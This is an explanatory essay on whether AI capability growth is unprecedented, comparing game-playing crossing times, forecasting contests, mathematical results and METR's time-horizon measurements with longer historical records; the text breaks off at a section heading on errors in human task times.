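# Is the growth of AI capability historically unprecedented? Seventy years of machine intelligence against long human timescales

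## The question and the first seventy years of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do things that take intelligence in people, such as using language, playing chess or proving theorems. Researchers usually date the field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956, so in 2026 it is seventy years old, a span that fits within one human life.

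People describe those seventy years in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one, researchers worked for decades on problems they had expected to solve quickly, and twice lost much of their funding. In the other, nearly everything that matters happened very quickly in the past few years. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, observe that the usual history combines the two into a long preamble followed by a revolution that began around 2012. They suspect that the more interesting question is whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and they doubt that plotting test scores over time can answer it.

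Calling AI's growth meteoric implies that it is fast and that it came without warning. The first claim, about rate, is that capability grows by a large percentage every year. Capability here means what AI systems can do, not how widely people use them or how much they earn. The second claim, about onset, is that the growth began or sped up abruptly, with little sign of it in the earlier record. Either claim can be true without the other. An investment that earns 40% a year for seventy years grows very fast but has no abrupt onset, while an invention that improves performance in one leap and then stalls has an abrupt onset but no sustained growth.

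A claim that the growth is unprecedented also needs a comparison. AI may be improving faster than in any earlier period of its own history. It may be improving faster than other technologies did in their best years, which is a harder standard because some of them, including computer chips, improved very quickly for decades. Or it may be fast compared with earlier changes in human history, namely the evolution of the human brain and the growth of the world economy. The answer can depend on the comparison. A field could break all its own records and still improve more slowly than chips did. Almost any successful modern technology looks abrupt beside human evolution, so that comparison alone does not set AI apart.

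### From Turing's game to the second AI winter

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed AI's most famous test before the field had a name. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" depended too much on how people use the words, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

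McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) named the field five years later in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which requested funding for ten people to work for two months. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to make a significant advance that summer on at least one problem, such as language, abstraction or machines that improve themselves. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the workshop, and the US military, chiefly through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), paid for much of the research that followed. Most of the leading researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. They predicted far more than they achieved. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that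 machines would be able to take over every human function in organizations in much less than 25 years.

Histories of AI usually identify two "AI winters", or periods of reduced funding. The World Economic Forum's *A short history of AI in 10 landmark moments* (2024) dates them to roughly 1974–1980 and 1987–1994. The standard explanation of the first winter starts with a 1973 report for a British research council, in which the mathematician James Lighthill opposed funding for a general science of machine intelligence. British support supposedly collapsed as a result. That same year, the US Congress barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose.

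Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that this winter never happened. His evidence is membership rather than funding. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, during the supposed winter, it had 3,500. Haigh allows that a few famous laboratories may have suffered, and their staff, who gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs, may have made those years seem bad for the whole field. His figures are good evidence against a general retreat from the field, but neither membership nor funding measures capability.

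He has no such doubts about the second winter, which he describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). In the early 1980s companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers have obtained from human specialists. The best known, XCON, began with 480 rules for configuring the computers of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), and DEC boasted that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But the rules needed constant upkeep. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other customers could afford anything similar. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale had warned a conference of a general collapse, which some colleagues already called an "AI winter" after nuclear winter, and by the end of the decade it had largely happened.

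Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, hit bottom around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s (Haigh, *Between the Booms*, Communications of the ACM, 2024). By that measure the slump lasted more than two decades, compared with seven years in the World Economic Forum timeline. The technology kept improving during the slump, though often under other names. IBM's speech group trained statistical models on large collections of text and did not think of the work as AI. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary home computers could transcribe continuous speech. Tracking the label "AI" therefore shows a deeper slump and a more sudden revival than tracking what computers could do.

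### Deep learning, language models and reasoning models

The revival came from neural networks, an old idea. A neural network is a program with many numerical weights, which training adjusts using examples. Frank Rosenblatt built one in the late 1950s with 512 adjustable weights. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicized a way to train networks with several layers of weights. The method needed a lot of data and computing power, and neural networks stayed marginal for another 25 years despite some commercial success in reading handwritten checks. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, took off in 2012, when the network AlexNet brought a breakthrough in image recognition.

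Attention shifted to large language models from 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. These models learn by predicting what comes next in vast amounts of text. ChatGPT made one available to the general public in late 2022. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, an article that divides the field's history into four eras, treats these models as different in kind from earlier systems. Each earlier system did the one job it was trained for, while a single language model can converse, summarize and write programs without separate training for each.

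Since late 2024, the leading developers have concentrated on reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They learn to do this largely through reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, checked several measures of AI capability and found that progress had sped up on three. All three emphasize programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and training can reward correct ones. Epoch AI cautions that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

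The latest results fit that caution. The evaluation nonprofit METR reports in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same work takes people. Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

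### When the clock starts

"Seventy years" assumes a starting date, and other dates have their defenders.

| Start | What counts as the beginning | Age in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | A mathematical model of networks of neurons | 83 years |
| 1950 | Turing's test and the first machines that learn | 76 years |
| 1956 | An organized research field with a name | 70 years |
| 2000 | Affordable computing power on the scale of a human brain | 26 years |
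| 2012 | The success of deep learning | 14 years |

The 1943 date refers to the work of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed, before digital computers existed, that simple on-off neurons can act like statements in logic. It appeals to people who see neural networks as central to AI and the rule-based decades as a detour. Max Roser's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (Our World in Data, 2022) starts its timeline in 1950 with Theseus, a remote-controlled mouse built by Claude Shannon. Theseus could find its way through a maze and remember the route.

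Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) has the most useful rule for choosing a start date. Davidson wanted to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, meaning software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. He proposes starting the clock at a date where earlier failure is very weak evidence about the chance of later success. The date matters because it changes the probability of AGI that a forecaster can infer from the decades without it. He mainly uses 1956 and treats 2000 as the serious alternative, because around then $1 billion could first have bought machines capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a rough proxy for the brain's computing power.

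Preferring 2000 implies that earlier researchers never had a fair try. But McCarthy and colleagues, while conceding that the computers of 1955 might be too small and slow, wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" and blamed programming. Neural networks later had to wait for data and faster hardware, which is evidence against their view, though better training methods also mattered.

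Davidson also tries much older dates. One is around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. One could even argue for 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work. Davidson replies that technology moved far more slowly in the ancient world, so an ancient year should count for much less than a modern one.

Starting in 2012 works for measuring how fast deep learning improves, but it cannot show that progress began suddenly, because it excludes the slower years before it. Roser raises a similar problem with tests that compare machines with people. Computers took more than a decade to approach human scores in handwriting and speech recognition, but only a few years on newer language tests. He points out that researchers could have started testing computers on language much earlier, which would have made the progress look slower.

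### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

Compound growth is easiest to describe by its doubling time, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is *d* months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2<sup>12/*d*</sup> a year. With a doubling time of seven months, it doubles 12/7, or about 1.7, times a year, which means it grows by a factor of about 3.3.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
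|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4-fold | about 6-fold |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | about 380-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | about 100,000-fold |

The first row is the pace people commonly associate with computer chips. The other two rows are close to the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete on METR's tests, which was about threefold a year before 2024 and has been about tenfold a year since.

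On a chart with a linear scale, all three curves run nearly flat and then turn sharply upward, as any quantity that keeps doubling does. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the last step adds 8, more than all the earlier steps together, so the apparent take-off sits near the right-hand edge wherever the chart ends. A field that had never changed its pace would still seem, to the people living through it, to have advanced slowly for a long time and then suddenly sped up.

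A logarithmic scale removes the illusion by giving equal height to equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. Steady doubling becomes a straight line, and the line bends upward only if the doubling time has shortened. An error that multiplies every value by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, which is one reason a growth rate can be more certain than the values used to calculate it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long its tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

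Roser's chart of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, uses such a scale. For the first six decades the line is roughly straight, with compute doubling about every 20 months. From around 2010 it steepens to a doubling about every six months, which raises yearly growth from about 1.5-fold to fourfold. But growth was already fast before 2010, since six decades at the earlier rate is 36 doublings, or about a 70 billion-fold increase.

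Training compute is an input, however. The World Economic Forum timeline uses the same two doubling times to conclude that AI is "getting twice as powerful every six months", which does not follow if "powerful" refers to capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which such a statement could be true. "Twice as much" makes sense only on a scale with a true zero and equal units. Two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one degree, and a pupil who gets six answers right out of ten is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. Operations, dollars and hours meet both conditions, but general ability does not. Epoch AI's combined index of test scores rises in a nearly straight line while METR's task lengths curve upward, and Lewis regards the two charts as showing essentially the same trend with one axis stretched.

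That is perhaps too bleak for some purposes, since an employer who pays by the hour has good reason to care about hours. But it does mean that any growth rate for AI capability depends on the unit chosen. So does any claim of a sudden onset, because rescaling an axis can create a bend or flatten one. Rescaling does not change order or dates, such as 1997, when a computer first beat a reigning world chess champion in a standard match.

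## Abilities with long records: board games, forecasting and open mathematical problems

A good way to compare AI's current progress with its past progress is to take an ability that people have long tested in one another and note when machines passed each human level. Rescaling the axis used to measure performance doesn't change the order of those levels or the dates when machines passed them. If machines once needed decades to get from weak human performance to the best and now need a few years, AI progress has sped up.

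### Board games and image recognition

Chess has the best record because players have numerical ratings. In the Elo system, the gap between two ratings predicts the result, so a player rated 400 points higher should score ten times as much as the opponent. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, puts a human beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, at 2882. The first complete chess program played at around 800 in 1957. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not prove a higher rating. AI Impacts therefore counts programs as passing the human range in 2006, when one called Rybka reached 2902, about 49 years after the first program played at beginner level. The 1957 rating may be off by a few hundred points because it comes from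 a graph whose own source AI Impacts could not find.

The rise from 800 to 2902 averages 43 points a year. Between 2006 and July 2020 the top program's rating rose by a further 656 points, or 47 a year. Ratings that programs earn against one another are not strictly comparable with ratings from human tournaments, but on these figures chess programs improved at about the same average pace before and after they passed the human champions. Every 120 Elo points doubles a player's odds, so a steady gain in points is compound growth in odds. The best program's odds against a fixed opponent doubled roughly every 2.8 years.

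Other games took decades too. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) estimates that draughts (checkers) programs took about 38 years to go from beginner to champion level. Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television in 1956 that could beat novices, and in 1994 the program Chinook took the world title from Marion Tinsley, who withdrew with cancer after six draws. Chinook never won a match against him, so 1994 may be too early an end date. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Katja Grace, 2020) gives more than 30 years for Go, but relies on informed guesses about how well the early programs played. StarCraft, a computer strategy game, took about 20 years from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts (2020).

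| Ability | Weak human level | Best human level | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

Image recognition is the exception. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled pictures, and a program gets a picture right if the correct label is among its five guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimated the level of an untrained person from five people who tried the task, whose median error rate was 19%. It set the top of the human range at 5.1%, the error rate of a researcher who had practiced on a few hundred pictures. AlexNet passed the untrained level in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another network passed the researcher's level in 2015 with 4.5%.

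That range is much narrower than the one in chess. Nobody competes at labeling pictures, so its upper end is one person with some practice, while the upper end in chess is the best of millions of players who have trained since childhood. The three years also exclude the slower progress before them, when image classifiers took at least 14 years to match an untrained person.

The apparent pace of progress on ImageNet also depends on the unit of measurement. *Performance trends in AI* (2017) originally described progress as slowing, but its author later withdrew the claim. Gains in accuracy have to shrink as scores approach 100%. The logarithm of the error rate fell at a roughly constant pace from 2010 to 2016, apart from a sharper drop in 2012, when deep learning arrived.

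### How wide is the human range?

These dates bear on a dispute about what will happen as AI approaches human ability in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, holds that the human range is narrow. Scott Alexander sets out Yudkowsky's argument in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. By this argument, the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, whether measured in evolutionary work, neurons or brain structure, although people picture the two gaps as about equal. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore get from the average person to Einstein in a day.

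Alexander had found this convincing and thought that Go supported it. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional without a handicap, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Grace's longer records changed his mind about the data. AlphaGo was a big leap, but Go programs had improved fairly gradually until then, and chess programs had taken about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best.

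Alexander then tries to explain how the range could be so wide. Grace suggests that people differ largely because they carry different harmful mutations. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but an engineer can't infer from that how hard the machine was to design or would be to improve. Alexander replies that the gap between a mouse and an average person should still be much larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

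Chess may be so foreign to the brain that most people can apply only a small part of their mental power to it. But if so, the human range should be narrow for driving, which relies on abilities the brain evolved for, and at the time self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst drivers and the best. Another possibility is that machines are far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others. Alexander accepts that this happens but finds it odd that the average falls within the human range so often. One of his readers answered that people stage contests with machines only where both sides have a chance.

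Alexander finds it hardest to dismiss the explanation that the human range really is enormous. On an imaginary scale where a mouse scores 10 and a chimpanzee 20, the least able person might score 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. A steadily improving AI would then be within the human range for most of its development, as chess programs were. He also concludes, less comfortingly, that if evolution got from 20 to 200 in a few million years, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

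The time a machine takes to cross the range of human ability depends on how fast machines are improving as well as on how wide the range is, but both sides treat it as a measure of width alone. Most of the board-game records date from before the doubling time of training compute fell from about 20 months to six. As a crude illustration, if crossing a range took a fixed number of doublings, the 49 years that chess needed would shrink to about 15 at the faster pace. Grace's data are therefore good evidence against a crossing in days at the old pace of progress, but much weaker evidence that future crossings will take decades.

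### Forecasting since 2024

Forecasting provides a recent crossing to compare with the older ones. Metaculus is a website where people put probabilities on future outcomes, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Since 2024 it has run tournaments for bots, programs that typically gather news and ask language models for a probability. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and Metaculus hides their answers from the bots. It then combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one and those of the professionals into another, and compares the probability each gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse.

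| Round | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The scoring is logarithmic. On yes-or-no questions, a deficit of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, and a deficit of 0.26 points means about 0.3% more.

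The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, but this does not show that the two sides are equal. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

The table's data are too sparse to date the change precisely, even though they look like a flat line followed by a jump. Each round had only about a hundred shared questions, and Metaculus notes that the true gap could have been about 15 points throughout the first four rounds. The next comparison with professionals came in 2026, so a steady climb during the second half of 2025 would look the same in this record as a sudden one.

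ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters, people who have unusually good forecasting records, using the Brier score, the average squared error of their probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that by October 2025 language models had overtaken the median member of the public, but GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. About nine months later, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that this gap had probably closed.

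Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that forecasting has no absolute scale, because a perfect record on easy questions is unimpressive. Forecasters can only be judged against each other, which suits a measure based on crossing dates. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that builds forecasting bots.

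### How long conjectures used to stay open

Mathematics has a record that goes back centuries. Capable people have failed to solve its famous open problems, often for generations, and a proved theorem stays proved. Researchers can therefore look up when a problem was posed and when it was settled.

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Asya Bergal for AI Impacts, estimates how long conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia stay open. Using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that accounts for cases still unresolved, it finds that the share of conjectures still open halves about every 117 years. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) uses 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which 60 had been settled. In its best simple fit, each open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being settled each year, which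 corresponds to a half-life of 69 years.

Neither study is precise. Bergal warns that people may remember an old conjecture because somebody solved it, or because it was especially hard. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their list is missing many problems that lasted only a few years or decades. They also found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, roughly in step with world population, so the pool of mathematicians was probably growing throughout. But the two estimates are close enough to be useful, and they suggest that of 100 well-known open problems, mathematicians should settle between 0.6 and 1 a year.

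### The mathematical results of 2026

High-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems for testing AI. By the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems that experts had designed so that only top specialists could answer them. They had also settled a few questions from the large collection left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine reported in *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from that collection, and asked what made it unusual.

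On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers, written by an unreleased internal model, on 372 open problems in 17 branches of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that these fully solve 63% of the problems and solve special cases of another 27%. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others by the time Leech et al. wrote, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

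One of the papers concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The conjecture is that all the function's relevant zeros lie on the center line of a certain strip. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin sliver that narrows toward zero width. The new proof excludes them from an eighth of the strip on each side. On November 20, about six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis, working with internal versions of the company's Claude models.

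The release surprised specialists who were already following AI closely. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses over the following days. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, found almost all the major open problems of his field on the list. He had expected this to happen, but not for about another year.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best measure of the wave's size. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that AI systems alone, or people with heavy AI assistance, resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That is more than were resolved in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

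At that pace mathematicians and machines would resolve 64 problems a year. In the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 they resolved at most 31, or 0.9 a year, so the rate rose about 70-fold. It is also 16 times the previous record of four in a year. The 0.9 falls within the range of 0.6 to 1 implied by the two Wikipedia studies, although those used different lists and methods, so djbinder's historical count is unlikely to be wrong by enough to explain the rise. Luck cannot explain it either, since even the record pace would yield only two resolutions in six months.

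### From solved problems to capability

A 70-fold rise in solved problems does not imply a 70-fold rise in mathematical ability or in the speed at which ability grows, and how much it reveals about either depends partly on which problems are on the list. Epoch AI questioned whether the problems in the early AI results mattered and how hard anyone had tried to solve them. Ranking problems by mentions addresses both doubts fairly well, since mathematicians seldom keep writing about a question that nobody cares about. But it favors problems with well-known names and large fields around them. A solution can also prompt a burst of new papers, which could raise a problem's position in any ranking that counts recent papers.

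ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) is a useful check because it ranks problems differently. Several language models compare problems in pairs and judge which is more important, counting fame, influence within mathematics and practical value. Leech and colleagues found 90 of its 500 problems, or 18%, in the October release. AI models are hardly ideal judges of which problems matter, but the wave appears large on both lists.

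Success rates depend even more on the choice of problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 represent a success rate of 9%, or about 6% counting only full solutions. OpenAI had previously announced a rate of 45%. Nobody can interpret the difference between 9% and 45% without knowing how the problems in each set were chosen. Two days after the release, the mathematician Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how it selected problems or how often it failed. Human success rates are also hard to find, because mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts.

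Three counts suggest that a minority of AI's mathematical results are counterexamples. A counterexample disproves a general claim with a single exception, and computers have long been good at searching for them. Leech and colleagues classify 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, as counterexamples. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题*, did a rough search of the summaries and found about 50 that mention a disproof or counterexample. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

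The burst may not have required any acceleration. Open problems are by definition unsolved, so a system that improves at a constant pace will solve none of them while it is weaker than the best mathematicians, and may then solve many within months of overtaking them. If most famous problems fall within a narrow band of difficulty, the number solved will jump as the system passes through that band. This extends Yudkowsky's argument about the human range to the region just above it.

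The low cost of each attempt adds to the effect. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost about the same, trying all 4,000 problems cost $400,000 to $4 million. No group of mathematicians could ever have worked on 4,000 hard problems at once. Part of the rise therefore comes from trying every problem on a list that had built up over generations, which can happen only once. At 64 a year, the 68 problems left in djbinder's top 100 would all be solved in about 13 months, but the pace would probably drop before then because the remaining problems are likely to be harder.

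The dates on which AI reached successive human levels in mathematics are better evidence of speed, because neither the backlog nor the width of the band affects them. Leech and colleagues recall that five years ago every AI system struggled with simple word problems from elementary school. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. In late 2026, djbinder describes AI as superhuman at solving open problems. On these accounts, AI went from the level of a weak pupil to beyond the best mathematicians at this task in about five years, compared with 49 years in chess. The endpoints are less exact than Elo ratings, and the human range in mathematics may be wider or narrower than in chess, but a tenfold difference is hard to attribute to loose definitions.

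Some mathematicians object that solving problems was never the purpose of mathematics. David Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) goes further and calls the October release industrial pollution. DeMillo and Lipton argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. On that view, 722 papers that few people have time to read add little to mathematics and take attention that other work needs.

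The argument casts more doubt on equating solved problems with progress in mathematics than on the count itself, because a proof that a computer has checked line by line is correct whether or not anyone understands it. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some. For now, the rise in solved problems measures how quickly AI can answer questions that people have already posed. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, notes that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be.

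It is less certain whether the break extends beyond mathematics. Forecasting suggests a general change, because bots that mostly rely on general-purpose language models caught up with professionals within about a year of the wave of mathematical results. Deep Blue's successors, by contrast, improved only at chess. De Neufville himself connects the progress in forecasting and mathematics. He had doubted that language models could produce insights at the frontier of human knowledge, but their mathematical results changed his mind.

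But mathematics is close to a best case, because automatic checking helps both in training and when a model discards its own failed attempts. In Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt discusses how progress could be uneven even within mathematics. Forecasts can also be checked, but only weeks or months later. People keep long records only of abilities they know how to score, such as chess, Go and ImageNet, which have clear winners or right answers. Work such as designing AI evaluations has no such record, so nobody can say how the present pace of progress in it compares with the past.

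## Test scores and task lengths since 2019

Most paid work has no long record like those for chess and mathematics. Researchers have tried to make up for this in two ways. METR times people on a set of tasks and estimates the task length at which an AI model fails half the time. Epoch AI combines the scores from dozens of tests into one number. METR's series goes back to 2019 and Epoch AI's to 2022, so they can show whether progress has sped up in the past few years, but not how today's pace compares with the 1960s or the 1990s.

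### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure for METR with 170 tasks, most of them in software. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, 97 take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. In January, METR (2026) released a larger version with 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, which makes the estimates for the best models more precise.

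Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the calculation in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR first pays software engineers to do each task and times them, typically collecting about four attempts per task. A program checks whether each attempt succeeded, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two successful attempts take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so one very slow attempt counts for less. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get valid times, often because too few people succeeded, and it used an expert's figure instead.

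Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times, with the same instructions and the same automatic checks. How long the model takes does not matter. From the results METR fits a curve for each model, which gives its chance of success *p* on a task that takes people a time *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub> *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more able model, and a higher β means its odds fall faster as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is the time *t* at which log<sub>2</sub> *t* equals α/β.

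Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of ten-minute tasks, which means odds of 9 to 1, and that doubling the length of a task halves its odds. The odds are then 4.5 to 1 at 20 minutes, 2.25 to 1 at 40 minutes and 1 to 1 at 90 minutes. This model's 50% horizon is 90 minutes, but its 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, is 22.5 minutes. Real models' success rates tend to fall more gradually as tasks get longer, which puts the two horizons further apart. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of about 14.

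When a model tries the same task repeatedly, it usually gets the same result. Nguyen and Fithian find that in 83% of cases a model either succeeds on all its attempts at a task or fails on all of them, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. So a four-hour horizon, which is a 50% success rate on four-hour tasks, roughly means that the model can do about half of those tasks and can't do the others.

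### From two seconds to 27 hours

The table below gives METR's estimates for models that were among the best of their time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the researchers who devised the measure, opens with the example of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes. METR has revised some of its figures, and the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is more recent than its February estimate.

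| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Doublings since GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 0 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 6.9 |
| Best model | March 2025 | about 1 hour | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 13.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 14.4 |
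| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours | 15.6 |

Between February 2019 and March 2025, the horizon doubled 10.8 times in 73 months, or about once every seven months. Kwa and colleagues found the same rate by fitting a line to the best models of those years. At that rate, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. The best public models reached up to 27 hours, and Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at 3.6 months. But the 27-hour figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so a growth rate calculated from the last two rows would partly reflect the change in tasks.

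The doubling time seems to have shortened in stages. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had seen reasonably good arguments for much faster progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by that August, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Instead, he saw progress somewhat above the old rate, with no very large jumps. Models passed eight hours about six months later, and by early spring 2026 at least one expert forecast for the end of that year looked too low.

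METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that anyone can easily extend the test beyond about 30 hours, the length of its longest tasks until recently. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR's November update adds much longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates. The human times are therefore least certain at the top of the scale, where the best models score.

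### Errors in the human times

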